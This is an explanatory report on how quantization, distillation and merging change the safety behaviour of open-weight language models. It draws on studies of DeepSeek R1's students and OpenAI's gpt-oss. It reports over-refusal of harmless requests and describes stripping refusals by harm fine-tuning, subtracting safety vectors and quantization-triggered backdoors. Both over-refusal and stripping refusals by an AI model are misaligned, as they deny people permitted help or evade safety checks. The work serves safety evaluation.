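Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift on the jailbreak prompts, but it did in a separate test where the model continues a compliant reply that has already been started. In that test, the 4-bit build produced harmful content for 24.2 per cent of the 562 requests, compared with 18.0 per cent for the original. Neither of the other models shifted significantly in this test. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies from the three models by hand, without knowing which build had written each reply. Based on those labels, the rise for Qwen2.5-3B was 19 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 33. The judge's estimate is probably lower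 because it often missed harm in replies that the software had cut off at the length limit.

No human labels support the Llama result. Compliance also fell by 7.2 points by the ratings of a second AI judge, Meta's Llama Guard, and by 5 points on a different set of harmful requests. Kaya calls the study pre-registered, and the main tests and decision rules were fixed before the data they concern. But the plan consists of dated entries in a private repository, which Kaya offers to show on request, and this is weaker evidence than a public registry would have been.

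### Random errors of the same size

Llama may become more cautious whenever its weights are disturbed, in which case every 4-bit build should shift the same way, or the particular errors in this build may have caused these shifts. To find out which, Kaya made builds whose errors were as large as the real ones but arranged differently.

If W is the original weights and E is the rounding errors, the 4-bit build is W + E. In the earlier example, rounding moved a weight of 0.31 up by 0.0114, to 0.3214. A mirror build, W − E, moves it down by the same amount, to 0.2986. A shuffled build uses the error from another weight in its group instead. Kaya made three shuffled builds of each model, and three more that replaced the errors with bell-curve noise of the same overall size.

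Kaya also scaled the real errors to half and twice their size. The table gives the shifts in percentage points, where a plus sign means more compliance or more harmful content.

| Error added to the weights | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real error, reversed | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Real error, half size | −5.8 | +2.7 |
| Real error, full size | −10.7 | +4.8 |
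| Real error, double size | −17.8 | +10.7 |
| Average of six random errors | −1.1 | +0.4 |

The full-size figures differ slightly from those of the actual 4-bit files because they come from 16-bit copies with the rounding errors added. In both models, the shift grows almost in proportion to the rounding error, and reversing the error reverses the estimated shift, although neither reversed result is significant by itself. Random errors produce shifts that average close to zero, so the direction of each model's shift came mainly from the pattern of the rounding errors.

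"Mainly" is needed because the random builds did not all stay near zero. In Llama they ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled builds averaged almost half the real shift. Six random builds per model are enough to show that the direction is not fixed, but they give only a rough estimate of how far an arbitrary error of this size can move a model.

The half-size build of Llama shows that a quality score can miss a change in compliance. Its perplexity on ordinary replies rose by about half a per cent, too little for a routine check to notice, but it already complied 5.8 points less often. Measurements inside the model did not predict behaviour much better. The real errors moved both models along the internal direction linked to refusal, as expected, but so did errors in several builds whose behaviour had not changed.

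### Builds with about the same number of bits

Two methods that use the same number of bits sometimes gave different results, as we would expect if the pattern of errors matters. The shifts below are in percentage points. MXFP4 is another 4-bit format, and Q4_K_M is llama.cpp's GGUF format at about 5 bits per weight.

| Build | Bits per weight | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun |
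|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8-bit | 8.5 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.5 | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | −5.2 | build failed |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −16.0 | −0.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 5.0 | +2.5 | −1.2 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in refusal rate for Qwen2.5-3B but not for Llama. MXFP4 reduced quality the most in every model but didn't change Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate. A safety result for "Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits" is therefore incomplete unless it names the quantization method. Kaya concludes that each build needs its own comparison with the original, and advises using 8 bits where memory allows.

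Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either model, and by Kaya's account no Q4_K_M build in Kadadekar's audit changed refusal by more than 3 points. That is reassuring for people who use this format, but it doesn't extend to other 4-bit files. An mlx-lm build that also uses 5 bits per weight did shift Qwen2.5-3B, so the extra half bit does not explain Q4_K_M's result. The evidence for Q4_K_M is also incomplete, because Kaya tested it in only two cases and without the optional calibration data, and the interval for Llama allows a rise in compliance of up to 6 points.

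Compressing a model's working cache has similarly irregular effects. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found no bit width that was safe for all eleven models they measured.

Kaya notes, citing earlier research, that someone can also deliberately prepare weights that behave well at full precision but badly once quantized.

### Nine models in which 4 bits usually did no harm

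A broader study suggests that the duty to test quantized versions could be lighter. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at six temperatures. A panel of six AI models judged the roughly 322,000 responses. The main measure was attack success, the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer. In seven of the nine models, attack success was the same or lower at 4 bits.

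The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which started with the weakest safeguards of the nine models. Its attack success rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent. Prasad and Pal suggest as a rule of thumb that 8-bit and 4-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. They worry more about temperature, because at high settings the verdict on a prompt often flipped between samples in vulnerable models, even when the average barely changed. Quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

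This is good evidence that 4-bit rounding doesn't usually destroy refusal, but weaker evidence that a developer can skip the test for a model that refuses well. In Kadadekar's audit, Llama 3.2 1B refused nearly everything at 16 bits and still had the largest loss of refusal, though the change of software may account for part of it. Prasad and Pal also used only one 4-bit method, and in Kaya's study Llama's result was different with another method.

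A model's behavior can also change when its result is reported as "kept or lowered". Kaya's 4-bit Llama would count as a success because it complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it would also refuse more harmless requests. A retest should include harmless prompts and report changes in both directions.

### How many prompts a retest needs

The number of prompts depends on the smallest shift that a tester wants to catch and on the churn. Let d be the shift and c the churn, both as fractions. For a paired test at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift (its power), the number of prompts is roughly

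n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × c / d²

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power. Suppose that 20 per cent of labels change, slightly more than in Kaya's 4-bit builds, and that the tester wants to detect a shift of 5 percentage points. Then n = 7.84 × 0.20 / 0.0025, or about 627. A slightly more exact formula gives about 625.

With 625 prompts, 125 labels would change, and a 5-point shift would mean about 78 changing in one direction and 47 in the other. If there were no real shift, the two counts would typically differ by about √125, or 11. The expected difference of 31 is 2.8 times as large, matching the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. Smaller shifts take more prompts to detect, with about 3,900 needed for a 2-point shift compared with about 155 for a 10-point shift.

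Testing both builds on the same prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. If the tester gave each build a different set, detecting a fall in compliance from 45 to 40 per cent would take about 1,530 prompts per build. But a paired test needs the original model's label for every prompt, so a developer who publishes only an overall refusal rate has not given quantizers the data they need to run one. Developers could follow the example of Kaya's release, which includes the judge's label for each numbered prompt but withholds the replies, many of which are harmful.

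A rule should require a second test, on new prompts, for any flagged build, because a quantizer who tests 20 builds at the 5 per cent level should expect about one false alarm even if none has changed. It should also require evidence that the shift lies within a stated margin. If it required only that quantizers find no significant shift, they could pass more easily by running small tests, which rarely detect one. Kaya set the margin at 5 points either way and counted a build as equivalent only if the whole 90 per cent interval for the shift fell inside it. With 20 per cent churn and no true shift, a build would need to be tested on about 685 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

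Kaya ran all the experiments, including the controls, on one Mac with 16 GB of memory in about 108 hours, so a volunteer could run a test like this on small models.

### Repairing refusal during or after rounding

Some researchers try to prevent or undo the damage, usually by adding the harmful requests that ordinary calibration data lack. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) patches a model after rounding. It runs the same prompts through the original and quantized models, then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's replies to its own. It changes only the weights that a sensitivity score marks as most important for safety. In a 4-bit Llama 2 7B, the patch reduced attack success from 42.2 to 1.8 per cent. The 42.2 per cent figure matches the paper's result for QLoRA, which fine-tunes a model as well as rounding it, so rounding probably did not cause all the damage.

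*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* proposes a method that leaves the most important weights unrounded. The method scores each weight by its effect on the model's output on safety and fairness examples, minus its effect on ordinary text. In the main test, it kept the top 60 per cent of weights at 16 bits. On harmful prompts in Korean, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers 15.2 per cent of the time at full precision, 9.6 per cent with plain AWQ and 66.1 per cent with protection.

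That protection takes a lot of memory. With 60 per cent of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, which is more than an 8-bit build needs. On two English tests, the method also worked with only 20 per cent of the weights protected, or 6.4 bits on average, which is a more useful saving. The Korean result is odd because the build gave more than four times as many safe answers as the original. It therefore did not preserve the original's behaviour, and the original's test results describe it badly.

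A third method needs no safety data. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, use ordinary calibration text and two reference models, the finished chat model and the version from before its developer trained it to follow instructions and behave safely. They adjust the model before rounding so as to minimise

L = D(chat) − 0.75 × D(untuned)

where each D measures how far the quantized model's word probabilities are from those of the reference model. A low L means staying close to the chat model and away from the untuned one. The second term covers only the words on which the two references differ most, since those are where the safety training left its mark. With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1 per cent on a multiple-choice safety test, against 57.5 for the best rival method and 62.6 at full precision. The rival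 had slightly better perplexity, so a quantizer who chose by quality would have picked the less safe build.

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) repair damage from fine-tuning while rounding the model. They show it harmful and harmless requests and choose the 8-bit rounding settings so that its activations on the two kinds move further apart, while those on harmless requests change little. This cut the share of harmful replies from 40.4 to 7.9 per cent in a Llama 2 7B that they had fine-tuned on data that was 5 per cent harmful.

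Someone quantizing a model could use any of these methods without the developer's help, if the developer has released the models the method requires. Each repaired file is still a new build with its own errors, and a method that pushes a model towards refusal can make it refuse harmless requests too. The repaired file therefore needs the same paired test as any other build, with harmless requests included.

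## DeepSeek's distilled models, and models made by merging

Distilled and merged models derive from at least two other models, so it is harder to say which model's test results should apply to them than it is for a quantized model, which has a single original that testers can run alongside it. The best-known distilled models date from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with 671 billion weights that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Few people can run a model that large, so DeepSeek also released six smaller ones, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It made them by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models to reason like R1.

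### What DeepSeek trained on what

The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the process, which in outline had four steps:

1. DeepSeek took its own base model and trained it by reinforcement learning, mostly rewarding it for correct answers. A base model can predict text, but nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.
2. This half-finished version of R1 then solved problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, several times each. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct solutions, with their reasoning.
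3. DeepSeek added about 200,000 other examples, such as writing tasks and factual questions, many of them from the training data of its earlier chat model, V3.
4. It trained the six Qwen and Llama models on these 800,000 examples, going through them two or three times, and stopped there.

R1 was trained on the same examples and then went through another round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded harmless answers. The six distilled models did not go through this round, and the solutions they were trained on came from a version of R1 that predates it. R1's published safety results therefore describe a later model than the one that generated those solutions.

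Five of the six students started from the weights of base models, so they had no finished safety training to lose, and any refusals they learned had to come from the 800,000 examples. DeepSeek's breakdown of those examples has no category for safety. The largest student started from a finished chat model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so it is the only one in which distillation could have overwritten Meta's safety training.

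DeepSeek reports five benchmarks for the students, all in mathematics, science or programming. It tested R1's safety much more thoroughly than theirs. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of the 1,120 risky questions in DeepSeek's own test set, and to 85.9 per cent when the testers added jailbreak prompts. With the filter that DeepSeek runs on its official service, the figures were 8.5 and 4.3 per cent. People who download the weights of R1 or a student do not get that filter, although DeepSeek advises them to build one.

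### The distilled models against their ancestors

A few weeks after the release, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the 70-billion-weight distilled model with the two models it was made from. They used existing test sets and had GPT-4o classify most of the answers.

| Test, per cent | Llama 3.3 70B (starting model) | Distilled 70B | R1 (teacher) |
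|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe answers, 5,694 prompts based on laws and company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 |
| Safe answers, 377 requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 |
| Safe answers, 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 |
| Jailbreaks that worked (lower is safer) | 82.1 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| Hidden or conflicting instructions that worked (lower is safer) | 25.1 | 39.0 | 40.2 |

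On the largest test, the student was less safe than both Llama and R1, and the gap is too wide to be chance, given more than 5,000 prompts. Someone who had test results for both models and assumed the student would match the less safe one would still have overestimated its safety. The student also did much worse than Llama with the code interpreter. The five-point difference on cyberattacks could be noise.

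Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation reduced safety in every test, but their jailbreak results contradict this, since the distilled model resisted more jailbreaks than Llama did. They also found that the distilled model's written reasoning was less safe than its final answers. On the largest test, 40.4 per cent of the reasoning was safe, compared with 46.0 per cent of the answers. Llama produces no separate reasoning, so it has no comparable figure.

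In March 2025, Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested all six distilled models in Chinese and described the results as before and after distillation (*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*). For five of the six, the "before" model is an Instruct version, but DeepSeek lists an untuned base model as the starting point. Those five comparisons show what a user gets by choosing the distilled model over a finished chat model of the same size, but only the 70-billion-weight pair isolates the effect of distillation.

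| Measure, per cent | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Distilled 70B | Six Instruct models, average | Six distilled models, average | Distilled models after safety training, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiple-choice questions on risky content answered correctly | 87.4 | 82.6 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 83.1 |
| Risky questions refused | 52.5 | 55.1 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Risky questions that drew a harmful answer | 6.9 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

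In the 70-billion-weight pair, distillation made the model worse at recognising risky content but halved its harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese text among DeepSeek's examples made up for Llama's limited training in Chinese. The distilled models were weakest on discrimination, where all six recognised less of the risky content and refused fewer questions than the Instruct models.

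The last column shows the students' results after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 50,000 examples, a mixture of safety instructions and reasoning. The students then did better than the Instruct models on all three measures, and their programming scores fell by at most about 4 points. A distiller who finds a safety problem can therefore reduce it with a small fraction of the 800,000 examples used for distillation.

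*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, reports a much larger loss. It compared reasoning models with matched chat models and scored safety as the share of adversarial prompts that failed to draw a harmful response. The distilled reasoning models scored 20 per cent, against 80 per cent for the chat models. The paper's summary chart also shows declines in five other areas, but these come from models trained by other methods, so no single model in the chart showed all six.

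Fine-tuning on written reasoning, one of those other methods, is close to what DeepSeek did. The toxicity score of models trained this way rose from 17.7 to 41.9 per cent under neutral instructions. They also refused 83 per cent of harmless questions about ethics, up from less than 1 per cent. A tester who counted only refusals might have thought these models had become safer.

### Teaching a student to refuse

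Including a safe teacher's refusals in the training data has not reliably made distilled models safe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that students trained on safe responses from R1 still produced harmful answers. The researchers traced this to five risky patterns in R1's reasoning, such as failing to consider safety at all, which appeared even when the final answer was safe. Discarding every example with such a pattern would have left only 6.6 per cent of the data, so they looked for ways to get better reasoning from the teacher instead.

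*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports a similar failure with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1 per cent of the time, yet models trained on its refusals became less safe. The researchers suspect that distillation magnified o1-mini's rare mistakes, and that a bare refusal doesn't pass on the reasoning behind it.

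Harmless training data can also weaken safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), three student models learned from ordinary instruction data, and attacks then succeeded more often on most safety benchmarks. On one benchmark, the success rate rose by 35 percentage points for a student based on Google's Gemma. Safety fell less when the researchers trained the students without the chat template, the layout that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Two students with the same teacher and data can differ in safety because of a formatting choice that few model descriptions would mention.

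A student's failures may also come from its starting model. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in students trained on safety reasoning to their base models. When the researchers drew eight answers to each harmful request, the student answered safely more than half the time on many of the requests it had failed, so one answer per prompt is a poor measure of such a student's safety.

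A student model can learn safety from its teacher under better conditions. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them word by word, so the student is corrected on its own mistakes. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned safety from the start of its training. The method worked best when the researchers mixed in ordinary instruction data. For a Llama 3.2 3B student, leaving those data out raised measured vulnerability to attack from 9.9 to 13.5 per cent and lowered general usefulness.

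### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can pick up a trait from data that never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the experiment in four steps, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example with cats:

1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for instance by instructing it that it is obsessed with cats.
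2. They ask it for something unrelated, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and collect replies like "845, 778, 982".
3. They fine-tune a student on those numbers.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it now answers "cat" more often than before.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) states that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Other researchers describe the effect as most consistent when the two models share a base. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5 7B.

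*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations. The numbers the teacher writes carry a faint trace of that vector, and the student learns a similar one. Training on data from a teacher given the vector but no instruction made the student give cat answers about 20 times as often as the untrained model, and removing the vector stopped the transfer. This would explain the condition about base models, because the same vector is unlikely to mean the same thing in two models with unrelated weights.

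Researchers still disagree about how general subliminal learning is. The title of one of the 2026 papers describes it as an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Even if the paper is right, the effect matters in practice, because LoRA is a popular way to fine-tune models at home.

Subliminal learning probably did not affect R1's six students, because they do not share a base model with R1. A student much smaller than its teacher cannot have started from the same weights. The risk is greater when, for example, somebody fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on answers from another model derived from it. To recognise this, a tester has to know which model was the teacher, and the records of ancestry on model hubs are often incomplete. Even developers may not know all of a model's teachers. DeepSeek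 found that the web pages used to train its base model included many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

Testing a student only on the skill it was taught is not enough, since a student trained on number sequences could pass every test of number sequences and still have acquired the teacher's trait. Searching the training data for the trait would not help. Testing only for traits the teacher is known to have would not help either, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that one trait in the teacher can shift related traits in the student.

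A general safety test would catch some of this. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) recommends that people who distil models for phones and laptops test the limits of the student's safety and its consistency over long conversations, as well as its benchmark scores. But subliminal learning can also transmit backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, and a general test is unlikely to include that trigger. When a student shares its teacher's base model, it is therefore worth requiring a record of which model was the teacher, as well as a test.

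### The arithmetic of merging

If A and B are the weights of two models with the same layout, weight averaging computes

merged = (1 − α) × A + α × B

where α is B's share. Task arithmetic works with changes instead. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model to get a task vector, τ, and then adds one or more such vectors to the base:

merged = base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂

Each λ sets how strongly to apply a change. Suppose a base model has only two weights, 1.0 and 2.0. Safety training moves them to 1.4 and 2.0 in one version, and medical training moves them to 0.8 and 2.6 in another.

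| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Safety-trained model | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Medical model | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Safety task vector | +0.4 | 0 |
| Medical task vector | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Average of the two trained models (α = 0.5) | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Base plus both task vectors (λ = 1) | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Safety training raised the first weight by 0.4. Only 0.1 of that increase remains in the average and 0.2 in the task-arithmetic merge, because medical training lowered the same weight. The task-arithmetic merge keeps the full medical change to the second weight. Real models spread both kinds of change over billions of weights, but the same conflict can arise. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that anyone who subtracts the safety vector from the safety-trained model can recover an unaligned one, which in this example has weights of 1.0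 and 2.0.

### Merges that lost safety and merges that restored it

Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that merging in one poorly aligned model can make the merged model less safe. They addressed this by using safety data when choosing the proportions. In the example, somebody who tried several values of λ and kept the one with the best medical score would have no reason to protect the first weight unless the scoring also included harmful requests.

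Later work suggests that checking the models that go into a merge isn't enough, even when all of them are safe. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes a merge of two versions of Gemma 3 1B, one trained to grade how harmful a request is and the other to refuse jailbreaks. In an equal merge, refusal overwrote the finer grading. The result comes from one small model and one deliberately chosen pair, so it shows only that such a loss can happen. In the examples from *AlignMerge* (2025), plain merging produced a small but important set of unsafe answers, some of which an automatic toxicity check would have passed. A merge constrained to stay close to its safety-trained parent model avoided them without copying that model's blanket refusals.

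Merging a chat model back towards its own base model also weakens safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, with mixing weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base models' level, roughly 43 to 60 per cent. Hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's score stayed between 60 and 62 per cent. The researchers argue that such merges create no new risk, since the base model is already public and any merge is at least as safe as its base. That is reasonable for attackers, who can download the base anyway, but it doesn't help a user who expects the safety of the chat model. A merge also isn't guaranteed to be at least as safe as its base, because a model whose weights lie between those of two others can behave unlike either.

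Several groups have used merging to repair safety:

- Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, mixed the weight changes from specialist training with those from safety training. The specialist models became safer and stayed useful.
- *SafeMERGE* checks a fine-tuned model layer by layer and blends in safety-trained layers only where the model has drifted from safe behaviour.
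- *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) presents a way to restore safety that medical models lost in fine-tuning, without additional training data.
- In *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026), a merged model improved on three safety benchmarks, and putting the original layers back generally lowered its scores.

These results show that merging does not always make models unsafe, but they are less reassuring about determined users. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) notes that researchers tested most safety-aware merging methods with fixed sets of prompts on a narrow range of models, whereas an attacker keeps changing the prompt until something works. A person who merges models normally has all the source models on disk and can run the same prompts through them and the merged model. Requiring that person to test the merged model, including with adaptive jailbreaks, is therefore practical, at least for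 small models.

### Derivatives that are more capable than their parents

The argument against retesting quantized models for dangerous capability doesn't apply to distilled models if the tested original is the student's starting model. That argument was that rounding rarely adds skill, so a test of the original sets an upper limit. DeepSeek compared two copies of Qwen2.5 32B, one trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and the other trained on the 800,000 examples.

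| Share of problems solved, per cent | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | R1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Training on R1's solutions gave the model skills that long practice on its own had not. Distillation can also strengthen harmful skills. In simulated phishing conversations, Zhou and colleagues' automatic grader scored the 70-billion-weight distilled model 1.96 out of 5 for social engineering, compared with 1.61 for its starting model, Llama 3.3. The distilled model also gave more useful help than Llama on harmful requests that both answered.

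Concordia AI's framework asks developers to find the worst case by fine-tuning their own models for harm. Even careful testing of this kind by Alibaba would not have been enough here, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5 before R1 existed and so could not have tested what the model might learn from it.

Testing R1's dangerous capabilities would give a better, though still rough, upper limit for the models distilled from it, since R1 beat the distilled model on all three benchmarks. DeepSeek's safety report covers harmful answers, bias, languages and jailbreaks, but it has no test of how much R1 could help a capable attacker.

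How much hazardous knowledge a merged model can have depends on the models that go into it. Merging a chat model with its own base model left hazardous knowledge about the same, as one would expect when both come from the same original training. Thakkar and colleagues' merged models kept their specialist knowledge, so they had more expertise than the safety-trained parent. Merging a biology specialist with a strong general assistant could plausibly produce a model more useful to an attacker than either one, and testing the two separately would not reveal that.

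An exemption for derivatives weaker than a tested original therefore makes sense for dangerous-capability tests of quantized copies, but it should not automatically cover distilled or merged models. New York's lawmakers included distilled models in the state's RAISE Act and later took them out. They could have kept them in and exempted a distilled or merged model only if whoever made it showed that it scores no higher than a parent already tested for dangerous capability.

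## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the versions that developers and governments test

An exemption for derivatives weaker than a tested model is only as reliable as the test of that model, which depends on which file the testers ran and how hard they tried to make it dangerous. OpenAI documented both in August 2025 when it released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion weights respectively. It published most of those weights in about 4 bits each, and it fine-tuned a copy of the larger model for harm to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

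### A release that was already 4-bit

Both gpt-oss models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and the model runs only four of them for each token. The experts hold more than 90 per cent of the weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company rounded these weights to MXFP4, a format that uses 4.25 bits per weight. When Kaya used the same format on Llama 3.2 3B, the model's compliance with jailbreaks fell by 16 percentage points.

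Kaya rounded a finished model, though, while OpenAI applied the rounding during post-training, when a model learns to reason, follow instructions and refuse. Training could therefore compensate for the rounding errors, and the models learned to refuse while using the same rounded weights that users would later run.

The file sizes confirm that OpenAI published the rounded version. The larger model has 114.71 billion weights in its expert layers and 2.12 billion elsewhere. If the others stayed at 16 bits:

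- 114.71 billion × 4.25 bits = 60.9 gigabytes;
- 2.12 billion × 16 bits = 4.2 gigabytes.

The total is 65.2 gigabytes, or 60.7 GiB, and OpenAI lists the file at 60.8 GiB. If every parameter were stored at 16 bits, the model would take up about 234 gigabytes, far too much for the single 80-gigabyte graphics processor that OpenAI intended it to run on.

In the notes that accompany the download, OpenAI writes, "All evals were performed with the same MXFP4 quantization." It adds in a footnote to its companion study that the model card's figures come from the release version. The card's ordinary safety results therefore apply to the file people download.

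OpenAI tested gpt-oss in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, so a 16-bit copy is the altered version. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) measured the smaller model's speed, memory and energy use at 16 bits. Converting a 4-bit value to 16 bits loses nothing, so a copy made that way should behave almost identically. But if somebody fine-tunes the 16-bit copy and rounds it back to MXFP4, the new build has the same label as the tested one. A rule requiring a retest of every "4-bit version" would include the file OpenAI had already tested, and wouldn't show what had changed in the new build. The rule would work better if it applied to any change from the tested file, whatever the number of bits.

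### What the larger model's results miss about the smaller one

OpenAI ran its ordinary safety tests on both sizes. It trained the smaller model separately rather than compressing the larger one, but the results show how much two models can differ even when one developer trains them with similar methods.

| Test, per cent | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe answers, jailbreak prompts about violence | 98.3 | 97.9 |
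| Safe answers, realistic conversations about violent wrongdoing | 81.7 | 74.4 |
| Safe answers, realistic conversations about personal data | 88.8 | 92.1 |
| Obeyed a developer's ban on a phrase when the user tried to get round it | 90.9 | 66.1 |
| Ambiguous BBQ questions answered correctly | 87 | 79 |

The two models seem to perform similarly on the jailbreak prompts. In the realistic conversations, the smaller model was less safe in 8 of 11 categories, and it was much worse at keeping to a developer's instructions. A business that chose the smaller model because it fits in 16 gigabytes of memory, but relied on the larger model's results, would overestimate how well the model would keep to the business's rules.

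OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger model for harm, which assumes that the smaller one is less capable. That assumption is mostly true. At the highest reasoning setting, the smaller model scored 71.5 per cent on graduate-level science questions, against 80.1 per cent for the larger. But on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the smaller model scored slightly higher with tools allowed, at 98.7 per cent against 97.9. Size is a reasonable guide to dangers that depend on knowledge, such as those in biology, but a less reliable guide to skills that depend on reasoning and tools.

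### Fine-tuning for maximum harm

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's companion study, argue that this leaves out what a determined attacker would do next. They imagined one with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Then they played the part themselves, in two steps:

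1. They gave the model more reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and scores on ordinary science questions held up.
2. They trained it further in two dangerous fields. For biology they used specialist data and practice in searching the web, and for hacking they used 264 exercises from security competitions.

One biology test shows why the first step matters. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, and a tester who saw only that score could easily conclude that it didn't know the answers. The fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

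In most other respects, OpenAI found the results reassuring. It mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High" in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing.

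The extra training made little difference in hacking. Neither the fine-tuned model nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either field, and the company released it.

Wallace and colleagues disclose that they ran these tests on a near-final checkpoint, not the released file, and describe the two as having similar capabilities. The difference probably matters little here, since the fine-tuning deliberately changed the model, but it would matter in a test of whether a particular file still refuses harmful requests.

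### How far a worst-case test reaches

If the most dangerous version that anyone can make is acceptable, weaker versions need no dangerous-capability test of their own. In symbols, let W be the developer's harm-tuned model, Q a quantized copy of the release and T the level of capability that the developer considers unacceptable. The developer measures W and finds it below T. If Q is no more capable than W, then

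capability of Q ≤ capability of W < T

and a separate test of Q would add nothing. The European Union relies on a similar comparison when it exempts some models that are no more capable than one already tested. For a plain quantized copy of gpt-oss, the first step is close to certain, because rounding rarely adds skill and W had extra training as well.

Whether W is the worst case depends on how well its makers built it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and patchy, that they gave the model fairly simple tools, and that they did not try restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out before training. Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation non-profit METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) sent 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. One that it declined was to let the model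 make several attempts in every test and keep the best. OpenAI expected this to help little, and in the hacking tests none of the additional methods it tried raised the score by more than four points.

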